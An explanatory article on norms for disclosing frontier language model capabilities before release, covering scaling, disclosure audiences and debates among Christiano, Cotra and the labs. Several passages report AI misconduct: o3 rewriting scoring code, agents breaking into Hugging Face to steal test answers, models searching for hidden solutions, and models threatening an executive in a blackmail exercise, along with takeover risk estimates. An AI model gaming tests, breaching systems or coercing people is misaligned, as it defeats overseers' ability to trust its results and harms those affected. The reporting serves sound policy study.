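# Norms for disclosing what large language models can do before they are widely released

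## What can be disclosed, to whom and when

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Norms for disclosing their abilities are shared expectations about what a developer reveals, to whom, and how long before or after public release. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable models and usually know what a new one can do weeks or months before outsiders do. The dispute over disclosing that knowledge took its present form in 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages. Laws now govern some of these disclosures, and the rest depend on company habit.

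### Why developers have to test for abilities

A large language model learns from examples. In pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, the developer runs an enormous quantity of text through a network. Whenever the network predicts the next piece of text badly, an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers that set how strongly the parts of the network act on one another. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The developer then refines the model with worked examples, human ratings and rewards for correct answers in subjects such as mathematics and programming. Nobody writes the model's abilities in by hand, so an engineer can examine every weight and still not know whether the model can translate Welsh or break into a server.

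One thing is predictable. Researchers measure a model's general performance by its loss, meaning how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Loss falls with computing power along a power law, roughly

loss ≈ a · C^(−b)

where C is the computing power spent on training and a and b are constants that the developer estimates from smaller models. Each doubling of C cuts the loss by the same proportion, provided that the size of the model and the amount of data grow in step. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, argued that this regularity makes large models a safer investment, because a company can estimate the general improvement before it pays for it.

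The formula is a poor guide to any particular ability. OpenAI built GPT-3 in several sizes, and versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters (roughly, weights) got three-digit addition right less than 1% of the time. The 13-billion-parameter version got it right 8% of the time, and the 175-billion-parameter version 80%. Ganguli and colleagues compared predicting overall performance to predicting a season's average weather, and predicting a particular ability to predicting the weather on a given day, which is less steady. Any one task is a tiny part of what a model can produce, so performance on it can change quickly while overall performance changes slowly.

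Some of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research into the inner workings of models, traces this objection to a 2023 paper by Schaeffer and colleagues. Suppose a four-digit answer earns credit only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right 30% of the time scores about 1%. At 53% per digit it scores 8%, and at 95% it scores 81%. These figures are invented, but they are close to GPT-3's results and require no sudden change in the underlying skill.

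The objection does not settle the question. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, sharp transitions also appear in continuous measures, and inside the network during a single training run. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) offers evidence for a way to reconcile the two views, in which a model acquires many small skills abruptly but their combined effect looks smooth. The researchers drew out an ability before it arose naturally by altering a few of the network's attention heads, the components that pick out relevant earlier words. Irregular progress is also common. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18. On the rest, performance was noisy, jumped, showed no trend or sometimes got worse as the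 models improved overall. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that the share might differ with other tasks or better forecasting methods.

Developers learn what a model can do by testing it, and they keep learning after release. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step greatly improved its answers. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that it had not explicitly trained Claude Mythos Preview to exploit software flaws, and that the skill followed from general gains in code, reasoning and autonomy. Bengio and colleagues describe the opposite problem, an "evaluation gap" in which good scores before release often overstate how useful a system is in practice. A capability result therefore applies only to the model version and test method used, and readers need to know both.

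### Four things that developers can disclose

Arguments about openness often run together four things that a developer can release separately:

- Capability results are findings about what a model can or cannot do, such as a test score, a demonstration or an expert's assessment.
- Model details are facts about how the developer built the model: its size, its architecture (the layout of the network), its training data, the computing power and the training methods.
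- Access to the model means being able to use it. This can be as little as typing questions into a web page or as much as holding the weights, and whoever holds the weights can run the model and alter it.
- Evidence about safeguards concerns the measures against misuse and against misbehaviour by the model itself. It includes which filters and monitors exist, and how they held up when somebody tried to defeat them.

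Developers usually report test results, risks and safeguards in a system card, which tends to appear on the day of release. These cards give far more detail about results than about the model itself. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview has more than 240 pages, and about one covers training data and process. It describes the data as "a proprietary mix of publicly available information from the internet", other datasets and text generated by other models. *Behold Mythos!*, a news article on two later Anthropic models, notes another long system card and lists parameter count, architecture, training data and methods as undisclosed.

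Access and safeguards can vary while ability stays the same. In September 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, and Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same model with a different level of protection. A reader could not tell from a score for the underlying model what an ordinary customer can get it to do.

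Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorted the parts of a release into the model itself, components that help outsiders analyse its risks, and components that help them replicate it. These categories overlap somewhat. Test results and training data both fall under risk analysis in this scheme, but a competitor could also use the training data to build a copy.

Test results about harmful abilities carry their own dangers. A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model could give serious help with causing harm. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists nine abilities to look for, including deception, help with acquiring weapons, and cyber-offence, which covers finding flaws in software and writing code to exploit them. It distinguishes these tests from alignment evaluations, which examine whether a model is inclined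 to use such abilities harmfully.

An information hazard is a risk that arises from spreading true information. Shevlane and colleagues saw four sources of it in this kind of testing. The test questions can serve as training material for someone else's model. The prompts and extra training used to elicit an ability may work on similar models. A model that researchers have made dangerous in order to study it could escape their control. Even the result alone can be hazardous, because others learn from it that the ability is possible. They compare this to the 1940s, when, according to a remark they cite, the most valuable secret of the nuclear bomb was that it was possible.

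### What, to whom, when and how

*The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) divides the release decision into four choices. The paper concerns access for outside researchers and proposes a board to review it, but the choices also apply to disclosure in general.

The assets a developer might release can be divided into direct and indirect ones. Direct assets let others use an existing model. The developer can run tests on a researcher's behalf, offer a paid or free interface, or hand over the weights. Indirect assets help others build a model: a technical paper, the training code, the data, or computing power. A paper counts as a release because a sufficiently detailed one could be as good as the model itself to a group with enough money, though in practice papers leave too much out. Capability results don't fit either category well. A table of scores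 doesn't let anyone run a model or explain how to build one, but it can show builders which goals are achievable.

A model's capabilities can be disclosed to trusted colleagues, to people who apply and are approved, or to the general public. As the audience widens, trust decreases, but the diversity of people who might notice a problem increases.

Liang and colleagues argued that access to a model should widen only after it has met a safety standard and enough time has passed for analysis, and that the decision should take account of which other models already exist. They also wanted developers to maintain a model after its first release as they would maintain software, with a channel through which users can report faults and developers can announce changes.

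The form of access also determines how far a developer can reverse a release. Structured access, where outsiders use the model through an interface the developer controls, lets the developer monitor use and withdraw the model. Downloadable weights allow neither, and Solaiman points out that users can remove the safety controls. Release plans can also fail, as when the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its developer had opened a hosted version.

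### The stages of a model's life

A model passes through up to four stages that matter for disclosure. During *training*, the developer saves snapshots and can test them, so the first signs of a new ability may appear well before the model is finished. In *internal deployment*, the developer uses the model for its own work, such as programming or AI research. A *limited release* gives access to chosen customers or partners. A *general release* makes the model available to the public as a product, through a paid interface, or as downloadable weights.

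Some models never reach the last stage, and the gaps between stages can be short. For example, Anthropic gave its staff access to Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026 and announced a limited release six weeks later.

The word "deployment" is ambiguous. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the governance of internal use, found that in most of the definitions it examined, "deploy" could mean more than public or commercial release. Much of the literature limits "internal deployment" to systems that only the developer can use. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) also include models available to customers if they do privileged work inside the company, such as generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure. This wider definition is more useful for disclosure, because a model that helps to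 train its successor can keep doing so after its release, and a system card written for customers may leave that use out.

### An example: a model that finds software flaws

Suppose a developer tests a snapshot halfway through a training run and discovers that the model can find serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used software. This ability, which no one asked for, would help both people who repair software and people who attack it. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal for an early warning system run by the US government, contains a scenario much like this one. The table adds recipients to that scenario and extends it to general release.

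| Stage | The public | A regulator | A third-party evaluator | A rival developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | That AI is becoming better at finding flaws, without naming a model | The test result, sample flaws and the security around the weights | The test method and a snapshot to try it on | That a model has crossed an agreed danger threshold |
| Internal deployment | That a stronger model is in use, and for what broad kinds of work | Who uses it, for which tasks, and how long it runs unsupervised | The monitoring system, with permission to attack it | Any serious misbehaviour that others should look for |
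| Limited release | A system card, with details of unrepaired flaws left out | The list of partners and the progress of repairs | Versions with and without safeguards | Ways in which safeguards failed |
| General release | Full results for the version on sale, and the flaws now repaired | Reports of misuse | Continued access, to test updates | The public results, plus private warnings about new attacks |

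The regulator has the most to gain from hearing early. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* lists what a government could do with the information: check whether other models of similar scale have the same ability, press the developer to guard the weights against theft, and use the model itself to find and repair flaws in critical infrastructure. In the paper's scenario, a hostile state builds a comparable model a year later and achieves very little with it. That outcome requires that potential attackers either do not yet know of the ability or cannot get hold of a model that has it. Otherwise, the private warning gives the government little extra time to prepare.

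Early disclosure lets an evaluator check the developer's claims and gives the developer a second opinion before it commits to a launch. For example, Charnock and colleagues cite David Rein of METR, a group that tests AI models, who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

A notice about a model's capabilities while it is still being trained would be of little use to most of the public, who could neither try the model nor check the claim. It would help people who maintain software, because even a vague warning lets them set staff aside to make many repairs at once, but attackers would read it too. Once the model is on sale, customers need the test results to judge what they are buying and what others might do with it.

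Deciding what to tell a rival developer is difficult. A rival warned about a dangerous ability has reason to test its own models for it and to avoid a training method that has gone wrong elsewhere, but it may also learn that it is behind and cut its safety testing to catch up. Shevlane and colleagues suggested a compromise in which developers tell one another promptly about alignment problems, report dangerous abilities only when a model crosses a high threshold, and withhold the rest until deployment.

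Developers have their own reasons not to disclose a model's capabilities to anyone. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, which draws on interviews with 66 experts, describes fears that information given to a government would leak, expose trade secrets or damage the company's reputation, and that those who report some findings could face legal penalties.

There are three broad positions on what a developer should disclose before wide release. The first is to tell the public what the model can do, even if the company keeps its training methods private. The second is to withhold results and model details, on the ground that they help rivals and attackers more than they help anyone else. The third is to disclose selectively, giving sensitive findings first to the few who can act on them, then to more people as the flaws are repaired.

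## The case for publishing capability results

Paul Christiano made the most detailed early argument for telling the public what models can do. Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, whose ARC Evals team (later METR) tested language models for dangerous abilities. In July 2023 the team asked him how much of its work it should publish. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Christiano (2023) argued that sharing such findings significantly reduces the risk from powerful AI, even though it also attracts investment and speeds up progress.

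Christiano wanted testers to share their tasks and methods, their results for particular systems, their impressions of what those systems did well and badly, and small design improvements that are hard to separate from the results. He was writing mainly about language model agents, programs that let a model work through a task in steps using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Many of his readers feared an AI takeover and suspected that measuring general abilities did more harm than good because it would speed up the field. Christiano agreed that it would speed up the field but disagreed with them about how much that mattered.

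### How information could lower risk

The first argument for publishing capability results is that developers who underestimate a model take too few precautions. How well a company should guard its model's weights depends on what a thief could do with them, so a low estimate of the model's abilities leads to weak security. Even cautious developers will put too much trust in a model's good behaviour during tests if they wrongly believe that it cannot distinguish a test from real use.

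Christiano expected evidence of dangerous abilities to be a major driver of government and company policy, unless a dramatic accident came first. He also expected it to affect policy more than it affected investment or researchers' interest. Some researchers design their work with this in mind. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team on the company's "blackmail exercise", an experiment in which models threatened to expose a fictional executive. The team member said the point was "to have something to describe to policymakers". The remark shows that researchers believe vivid results influence policy, but it doesn't establish that they do. A result chosen for its vividness may also mislead policymakers about how common the behaviour is.

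Events in 2026 only partly support this step. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing their reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for success, after a series of incidents in which AI agents misbehaved. Evidence of danger did change the companies' behavior, but it came from accidents, the exception Christiano had allowed for, and it is unclear whether published test scores would have had the same effect.

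Third, Christiano argued that publication informs outsiders more than insiders. People who work with language models every day already have a good sense of what the models can do, so a written account adds most for people who don't. Those pushing hardest for faster progress are also the least sensitive to new information. They are already running short of chips, money and trained researchers, so extra enthusiasm helps them less and less, whereas governments respond more to clarity and consensus. Christiano also doubted that silence holds back many ideas. He gave the example of step-by-step prompting, which several people discovered independently within two months of GPT-3's release. It spread slowly because few people had access to the model and the method did not yet work very well.

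This step is more convincing for released models than for unreleased ones. Engineers at a rival company can try a released model, so they will learn little from a report on it. Before release they don't have access, and a published result may be the first they hear of a new ability. Christiano's argument doesn't settle how much they gain from it, which is an empirical question.

Christiano believed that realistic improvements in understanding could cut risk by "tens of percent" in relative terms, so a 20% cut would reduce a 10% risk to 8%. He also guessed that the benefits of sharing information about capabilities were 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from acceleration. If the benefit were a 20% cut, acceleration would add back 2% to 4% of the original risk. He called the ratio a "wild guess" and did not consider the post a complete or convincing argument. He wanted to state his view about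 as clearly as the opposing one, which its supporters had mostly not written down. He thought neither choice was safe by default, because trying to limit public understanding could itself end in catastrophe.

### What a lost day is worth

Christiano thought accelerating AI progress was less harmful than it looked, because faster progress now would mean somewhat slower progress later. In 2023 companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models. If they were spending only millions on agents, many cheap improvements would go unmade. When investment later grew, developers would make all those improvements at once, with more powerful models. Making some of them early would leave fewer for later, slowing progress when it was most dangerous.

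The trade-off can be written as simple arithmetic. Speeding up progress by one day costs a day of preparation now. Suppose that it returns r days later, and that each of those is worth w of today's days. The net value, measured in today's days, is

net value = rw − 1

Christiano guessed that r was 0.5 and that w was about 2 for technical safety research, which gives exactly zero. He was sympathetic to estimates of r from 0 to 0.9, and the table shows how much the result changes with r.

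| Days returned later (r) | A later day is worth 1 day now | Worth 2 days | Worth 4 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.8 | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1.0 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

With w at 2, each day of acceleration loses six-tenths of a day if r is 0.2 and gains eight-tenths if r is 0.9. Acceleration could therefore be a net loss or a net gain within the range that Christiano found reasonable. He leaned towards a net gain because he thought w might be much higher than 2. For policy work, he thought a day in 2023 was worth far more than two days a few years earlier, and he expected that value to double several more times. Even so, he strongly discouraged anyone from speeding up agents as a way to improve safety.

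The value of r also depends on the kind of progress. It must average zero across all kinds, because making everything happen a day sooner just brings powerful AI a day closer. Christiano reasoned that r is above average in neglected areas, which have room to expand later, and below average in well-funded ones. He estimated that r is above zero for software and well below zero for computer chips. If r is negative, the result is worse than losing one day. For example, the net value is −1.6 when r = −0.3 and w = 2.

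One reader of the post thought that early work on agents would build skill as well as use up easy improvements, so developers could exploit stronger models faster when they arrived. Christiano had heard this view before and thought that both theory and the previous ten years of AI were evidence against it. He conceded that the issue was not straightforward, and neither he nor the reader measured r.

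Both r and w have probably fallen since 2023. Agents are no longer a neglected area, which by Christiano's reasoning lowers r. The premium on later days, w, also shrinks as the dangerous period gets closer. Once that period begins, w is close to 1, and acceleration loses time whenever r is below 1.

Christiano's recent statements fit this change. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he estimated the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. By November, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the risk of AI takeover in the coming year closer to 10% than to 1%. He also estimated a one-in-three chance of superintelligence, meaning AI much better than humans at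 almost everything, within a year if development does not slow.

In the same interview, he said that companies should stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect them. Otherwise, he argued, if the companies later slowed down for safety, an adversary could steal their methods and race ahead (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He thought fixing security would take months, perhaps up to a year, and admitted that few people shared his view.

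In his September statement, Christiano asked developers to share evidence about risk and about how well their precautions work, and none of this is an argument against publishing test results. But it does weaken his earlier reassurance that the benefits of some acceleration would make up for its harms. If publishing a result speeds up progress now, the benefits of publishing have to outweigh more of that harm.

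### The premise that agents were safe

Christiano's second reason in 2023 for not worrying about speeding up agents was that he thought they were an unusually safe way to build powerful AI. An agent such as AutoGPT prompted a language model for one step at a time, and a person could read and judge each step. He also thought better agents would let developers reach a given level of usefulness with weaker, less opaque models.

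Christiano saw little pressure towards reward hacking in such agents because nobody had to give them a measurable goal. A system reward hacks when it gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. He thought agents could become as useful as humans before any serious reward hacking appeared.

One reader expected developers to train agents end to end, rewarding success on complicated tasks and letting the training find whatever methods worked, which would make the agents hard to audit. Christiano replied that end-to-end training would probably make at most a marginal difference to agents' performance. Another reader pointed out that even an agent that worked step by step might learn to fool the model judging its steps.

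The readers were right about reinforcement learning. Christiano himself wrote in 2026 that developers now train agents with it "to get as much reward as they can". Reward hacking followed this kind of training. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how o3, an OpenAI model, rewrote scoring code and looked up stored answers. METR caught it cheating in 0.7% of runs on one large set of software tasks, and in every run of one AI research task. METR asked o3 ten times whether one such plan matched the user's intention, and it answered no every time, so the cheating did not come from misunderstanding what people wanted. Instructions not to cheat made almost no difference on the task where METR tried them.

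Some evidence also suggests that reinforcement learning contributes to the problem. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compares two models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek that share an architecture and pre-training. The one that DeepSeek then trained mainly by reinforcement learning exploited loopholes in 13.9% of runs, compared with 0.6% for the other. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the two models differ in all of their later training. Such training also does not make frequent cheating inevitable, since Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 exploited no loopholes in the standard tests. However, models with rates near zero cheated more on harder versions of the tasks.

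Difficulty had a similar effect in a November 2026 experiment. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave coding models 20 hard problems in a sealed environment from which he had removed the solutions. Nearly every model searched for a solution anyway. Gui chose the problems because they were likely to provoke cheating, and models rarely tried to cheat on easy ones, so the experiment cannot show how often models cheat in ordinary use.

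METR considered the behaviour it saw in 2025 relatively benign, so that behaviour might not have disproved Christiano's forecast about "serious" reward hacking. The forecast became hard to defend in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. The Decoder reported that METR had documented dozens more incidents of agents acting against their developers' or users' intentions, across all the major AI companies.

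Christiano valued agents whose reasoning people could read, and that part of his picture has held up, since readable reasoning has proved useful for catching cheating. METR wrote a classifier to look for cheating in o3's written reasoning, and OpenAI ran it on 2,752 of METR's past queries. METR's staff read the flagged cases and confirmed that the model had been reasoning about how to cheat.

The wider argument for publishing still holds despite the failure of this premise. The safety of agents was a reason to think that acceleration would do little harm. The benefits of understanding (better precautions and better policy) do not depend on agents being safe, and Christiano did not include agent safety in his ratio of 5 to 10. In the discussion under his post, he said the two arguments were independent and either was enough to justify sharing.

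If better agents are not especially safe, then publishing the prompts and tools that make an agent work better is riskier than publishing its test results. But it is hard to publish one without the other, because a score means little without the test method, including the prompts and tools used. Reward hacking makes the method even more important. METR tries to exclude successful cheating from the scores it reports but warns that it may miss some, so a reader who sees only a score cannot tell whether the model cheated.

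In 2023, shortly after Christiano's post appeared, ARC Evals compromised by describing its tests of GPT-4 and Claude but leaving out the transcripts and the details of its agents. It reported how many agents had completed each task, which made it harder to compare models and gave companies less reason to compete for the best score. With the same aim, a reader had suggested publishing only the best result on each task, without saying which model achieved it. Christiano thought the team should eventually share considerably more.

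### The unilateralist's curse

Even a good argument for publishing does not settle who should decide. If several well-meaning people hold the same sensitive finding and any of them can publish it, the person most optimistic about the consequences will publish, and that person is also the most likely to have overestimated the benefits. This problem, called the unilateralist's curse, matters for disclosure because nobody can withdraw a fact once others have read it.

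The danger grows with the size of the group. If publication would be harmful, and each of n people independently has a probability p of thinking it good, the chance that at least one of them publishes is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each person independently has a 10% chance of deciding to publish, the chance that at least one does is 65% with ten people and more than 99% with 47. Real judgements are not independent, because people read the same arguments and talk to one another, so the actual chances would be lower. The usual protection is to find out what the others think and not to act against the majority. Christiano accepted this rule and believed that most researchers concerned with AI safety favoured sharing. He said that evidence of majority opposition would make him more sceptical.

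Ajeya Cotra collected some evidence on this a few weeks later. She then worked at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, and wanted to issue a request for proposals (RFP), inviting researchers to apply for grants to measure what language models could do in the real world. She expected the work to bring superhuman AI closer but thought the benefits were greater. Before going ahead, she surveyed 47 relatively senior people who had worked full-time for several years on reducing existential risk from AI. Her main question was "Ignoring opportunity cost, would running this RFP be positive or negative", and she asked for each respondent's "all-things-considered view".

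Thirty people replied, and 25 were in favour, with 11 answering "positive" and 14 "lean positive". Four had no idea, one leaned negative, and nobody chose "negative". Even if all 17 non-respondents had been opposed, the 25 would still be a narrow majority of the 47. Their first instincts were more divided, as 16 people felt positive and 11 felt torn or found the question complicated. Open Philanthropy went ahead, and Cotra announced the grants that November in *Two New Requests for Proposals* (2023).

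The survey is weak evidence about what a developer should disclose. It asked about grants for studying language models and did not mention the results of a company's unreleased model. Cotra chose the recipients, gave her own opinion in the invitation and worked for an organisation that funded much of the field. A critic objected to this and to the replies not being anonymous. One respondent, Christiano, was married to Cotra, which she disclosed and which made ARC Evals ineligible for the money. Still, she had tried to include people from different schools of thought, and people who work on existential risk have more reason than most to fear acceleration. Their approval shows that this fear did not lead most of them to oppose measurement.

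The respondents' doubts are more informative than the totals. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, answered that he had no idea. He thought that tests might create a false sense of security while missing the real problems. He also saw no workable plan for responding when dangerous abilities appeared. This seriously challenges Christiano's argument about policy, because publishing a warning that nobody can act on still accelerates AI development.

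Another respondent, Oliver Habryka, leaned positive but would have objected if the grants had paid for a $5 million training run on game environments. He was comfortable with projects costing less than $1 million. He accepted measurement as long as it did not involve building much more capable agents.

### Publishing the evidence behind a judgement

By 2026 Cotra had joined METR, and her focus had shifted from whether to measure models to what testers should publish about the risks. She argues that companies' safety claims are mostly too vague to verify. Companies report scores on alignment tests, for example, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught their models to do well on those tests. She wants companies and outside investigators to produce much more evidence about the risk of losing control of AI. She also wants investigators to practise "evidence transparency", publishing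 as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions so that other scientists can form their own views.

One expected benefit of publishing capability results is that companies would learn from one another. Social and legal obstacles make it difficult for competitors to exchange detailed information in private, so their researchers rely on each other's papers and system cards. These rarely contain enough detail to copy a safety method and test whether it works elsewhere. Shared technical standards would need that kind of detail.

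The second benefit is that scientists outside the companies could join the debate. They would suffer from a catastrophe as much as anyone but have much less to gain from speed, and Cotra expects that their participation would change how standards balance safety against speed. The third is that outsiders could check the evaluators' work. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, nobody can tell whether its investigation was any good, and a company could hire a friendly evaluator.

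The first of these benefits is at odds with Christiano's 2023 argument. He played down the harm from publishing because he expected insiders to learn little from it, whereas Cotra wants insiders at rival companies to learn enough to reproduce each other's work. The two positions are compatible if the published details concern monitoring and other safeguards, which rivals ought to copy. They are harder to reconcile for alignment training, because describing how a company trains its model to behave well may also reveal how it trains the model in general.

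Cotra admits that full transparency is out of reach because evaluators have limited time and companies will insist on removing trade secrets. Her example is an investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, for which she and two colleagues spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. They published an appendix on their methods but withheld their prompts and code. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. Readers cannot check that statement, and Cotra accepts that outsiders will generally have to trust evaluators not to lie.

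## The case for withholding results and model details

Companies that keep information about their models to themselves give four main reasons. Published methods speed up every developer, including careless ones. News of a new ability attracts investment and imitators. Some details help people who intend harm. Finally, secret information has commercial value. Each reason applies to a different kind of information, so a company that cites them all can withhold more than any of them justifies.

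### What each reason covers

The concern about methods also applies to model details. If a developer finds a cheaper way to train a strong model and publishes it, every other developer can use it. In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues reviewed how biology, cybersecurity and nuclear research handle dangerous knowledge, and argued that open publication favours the least cautious. Even if nine in ten groups building advanced AI are careful, the tenth may be the most likely to train and release a dangerous model, and it can read the same papers as the others. Secrecy helps the leaders stay ahead, which gives them time for safety work. Wasil and colleagues cite DeepMind's 2022 study of its Chinchilla model, which showed how to divide computing power between a model's size and its training data, as a paper that may have enabled more groups to build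 powerful models. They admit that the argument depends on the leaders being responsible.

Capability results and demonstrations can attract investment and imitators because a rival doesn't need to know how a model works to conclude that a goal is within reach and worth paying for. Before launching GPT-4, OpenAI asked forecasters with good track records how the launch's timing and publicity would affect "acceleration risk", meaning a race that lowers safety standards, spreads bad norms and brings powerful AI sooner. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), they predicted that waiting another six months would reduce this risk, as would publicizing the launch less than GPT-3's. OpenAI called its forecasting experimental, and it had learned from recent launches that limiting publicity does little when people can easily try a striking new ability. The argument for withholding results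 is therefore strongest before release, when outsiders have no other way to learn about them.

Misuse is a concern with anything that makes an attack easier, such as details of unrepaired software flaws, prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, or model weights. It is rarely a concern with a test score alone, and a parameter count seems unlikely to help a criminal. In the few cases where it applies, misuse is the most persuasive of the four reasons for withholding, because disclosure can directly harm people who had no part in the decision.

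Most of the commercial value is in model details. A company may pay for many failed experiments before it finds a method that works, and a rival that reads about the method can skip those failures. If competitors learned of every discovery at once, companies would have less reason to pay for research. This is the usual argument for trade secrets, and it doesn't depend on safety. Companies also have plenty of commercial reason to hide bad test results, but none to hide good ones, which help them sell.

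Wasil and colleagues strengthen all of these reasons by pointing out that a developer can publish withheld information later but cannot take it back once others have read it. This favours waiting when uncertainty is deep. Waiting also has a drawback, though, because a warning that arrives after an attack has lost most of its value.

### Where three companies drew the line

OpenAI set the pattern in March 2023 with its report on GPT-4, which gave many results, including some poor ones, but almost nothing about how OpenAI had built the model. GPT-4 scored in around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, where its predecessor GPT-3.5 had scored in the bottom 10%, but it ranked below the 5th percentile in competitive programming. OpenAI withheld the architecture, size, hardware, computing power, training data and training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety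 implications" of such models. It planned to give further technical details to third parties who could advise it on weighing these concerns against the scientific value of openness.

OpenAI had been more open before, releasing GPT-2 with its full architecture, but outside researchers now had to guess about GPT-4. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense*, a survey from the same month (2023), criticized the GPT-4 report for lacking almost all the necessary details, and used one of the report's graphs to estimate a size of about 17 trillion parameters, nearly 100 times that of GPT-3. Almost two years later, *Comprehensive Analysis of Transparency and Accessibility of ChatGPT, DeepSeek* (2025) still listed GPT-4's training data, fine-tuning and structure as undisclosed.

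OpenAI did not explain which details it withheld for safety and which for competitive reasons. The risk of misuse is a poor reason to hide a model's size or the hardware used to train it. If safety does justify hiding them, the danger must be that disclosure would accelerate AI development, and in that case safety and competition are both reasons to withhold the same details.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divided the company's research into work that makes models more capable, work that makes them better behaved, and work that tests whether they are in fact better behaved. Anthropic generally did not publish the capability work because it did "not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It also tried to be careful about demonstrating what its models could do. It had trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research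 instead of releasing it, and began to deploy Claude only when the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

By 2026 Anthropic had become far more open about results, announcing new abilities prominently and reporting test results at length in its system cards. Those cards still contain very little about how the models are trained. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *What could be more topical on the EAF*, accuses Anthropic's leaders of having given early investors and staff the impression that the company would release only "second-best" models. According to the critic, Anthropic then released models that it described as advancing the frontier, without clearly acknowledging a change of policy. In 2023 Anthropic promised only to be "thoughtful" about demonstrating frontier abilities, which is a looser commitment than the impression the critic describes.

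OpenAI has also become more willing to announce results early. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that in September 2026, before broadly releasing its Astra model, OpenAI disclosed that the model had reached a "critical" threshold in cybersecurity. OpenAI initially limited the model's most powerful cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers.

Google DeepMind had a stronger tradition of publishing before it moved towards secrecy. Its co-founder Demis Hassabis told Time in 2023 that the field had to start thinking about "freeloaders", including nation states, who read others' research without contributing any. He suggested that the culture of open publishing might have to end. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had imposed a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive generative AI papers. Researchers also needed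 several approvals before publishing, according to *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing research.

In January 2026, Hassabis still had mixed feelings about the decline in sharing. In an interview for *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* (Albergotti, 2026), he blamed commercial pressure for the decline and called it "a shame on the one hand, but it's understandable". He also thought slower progress might be a good thing.

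Secrecy may hide less from rivals than from everybody else. People at top labs told Albergotti that staff change companies so quickly that the research might as well be public. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, cites figures from the data company Zeki showing that, of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind over the previous 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. If they take the important ideas with them, secrecy does little to slow the leading companies, while academics and smaller developers lose access. But Hassabis's view that less sharing has slowed the field suggests that much of the knowledge doesn't leave with departing staff.

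### Does a publication help attackers or defenders more?

The argument about misuse assumes that attackers gain more from a publication than defenders do. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, examined when that is true. They wrote the paper during the dispute over OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, in which both sides borrowed their arguments from computer security.

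How much attackers gain from a disclosure depends on whether they can use the knowledge and whether they would have obtained it anyway. The people who gain most are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it, a group Shevlane and Dafoe place in a "Goldilocks zone." Who falls in this zone depends on what the researcher releases. A scientific insight mainly helps highly skilled groups that had not quite reached it. Code helps people who couldn't have written it from the paper, and model weights help those who couldn't afford to train the model.

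Publication helps defenders if it alerts them to a danger they had missed or helps them find a solution, but only when a solution exists and is practical to spread. For example, a blueprint for a uranium-enrichment centrifuge helps a country build a bomb without helping anyone build a better bunker.

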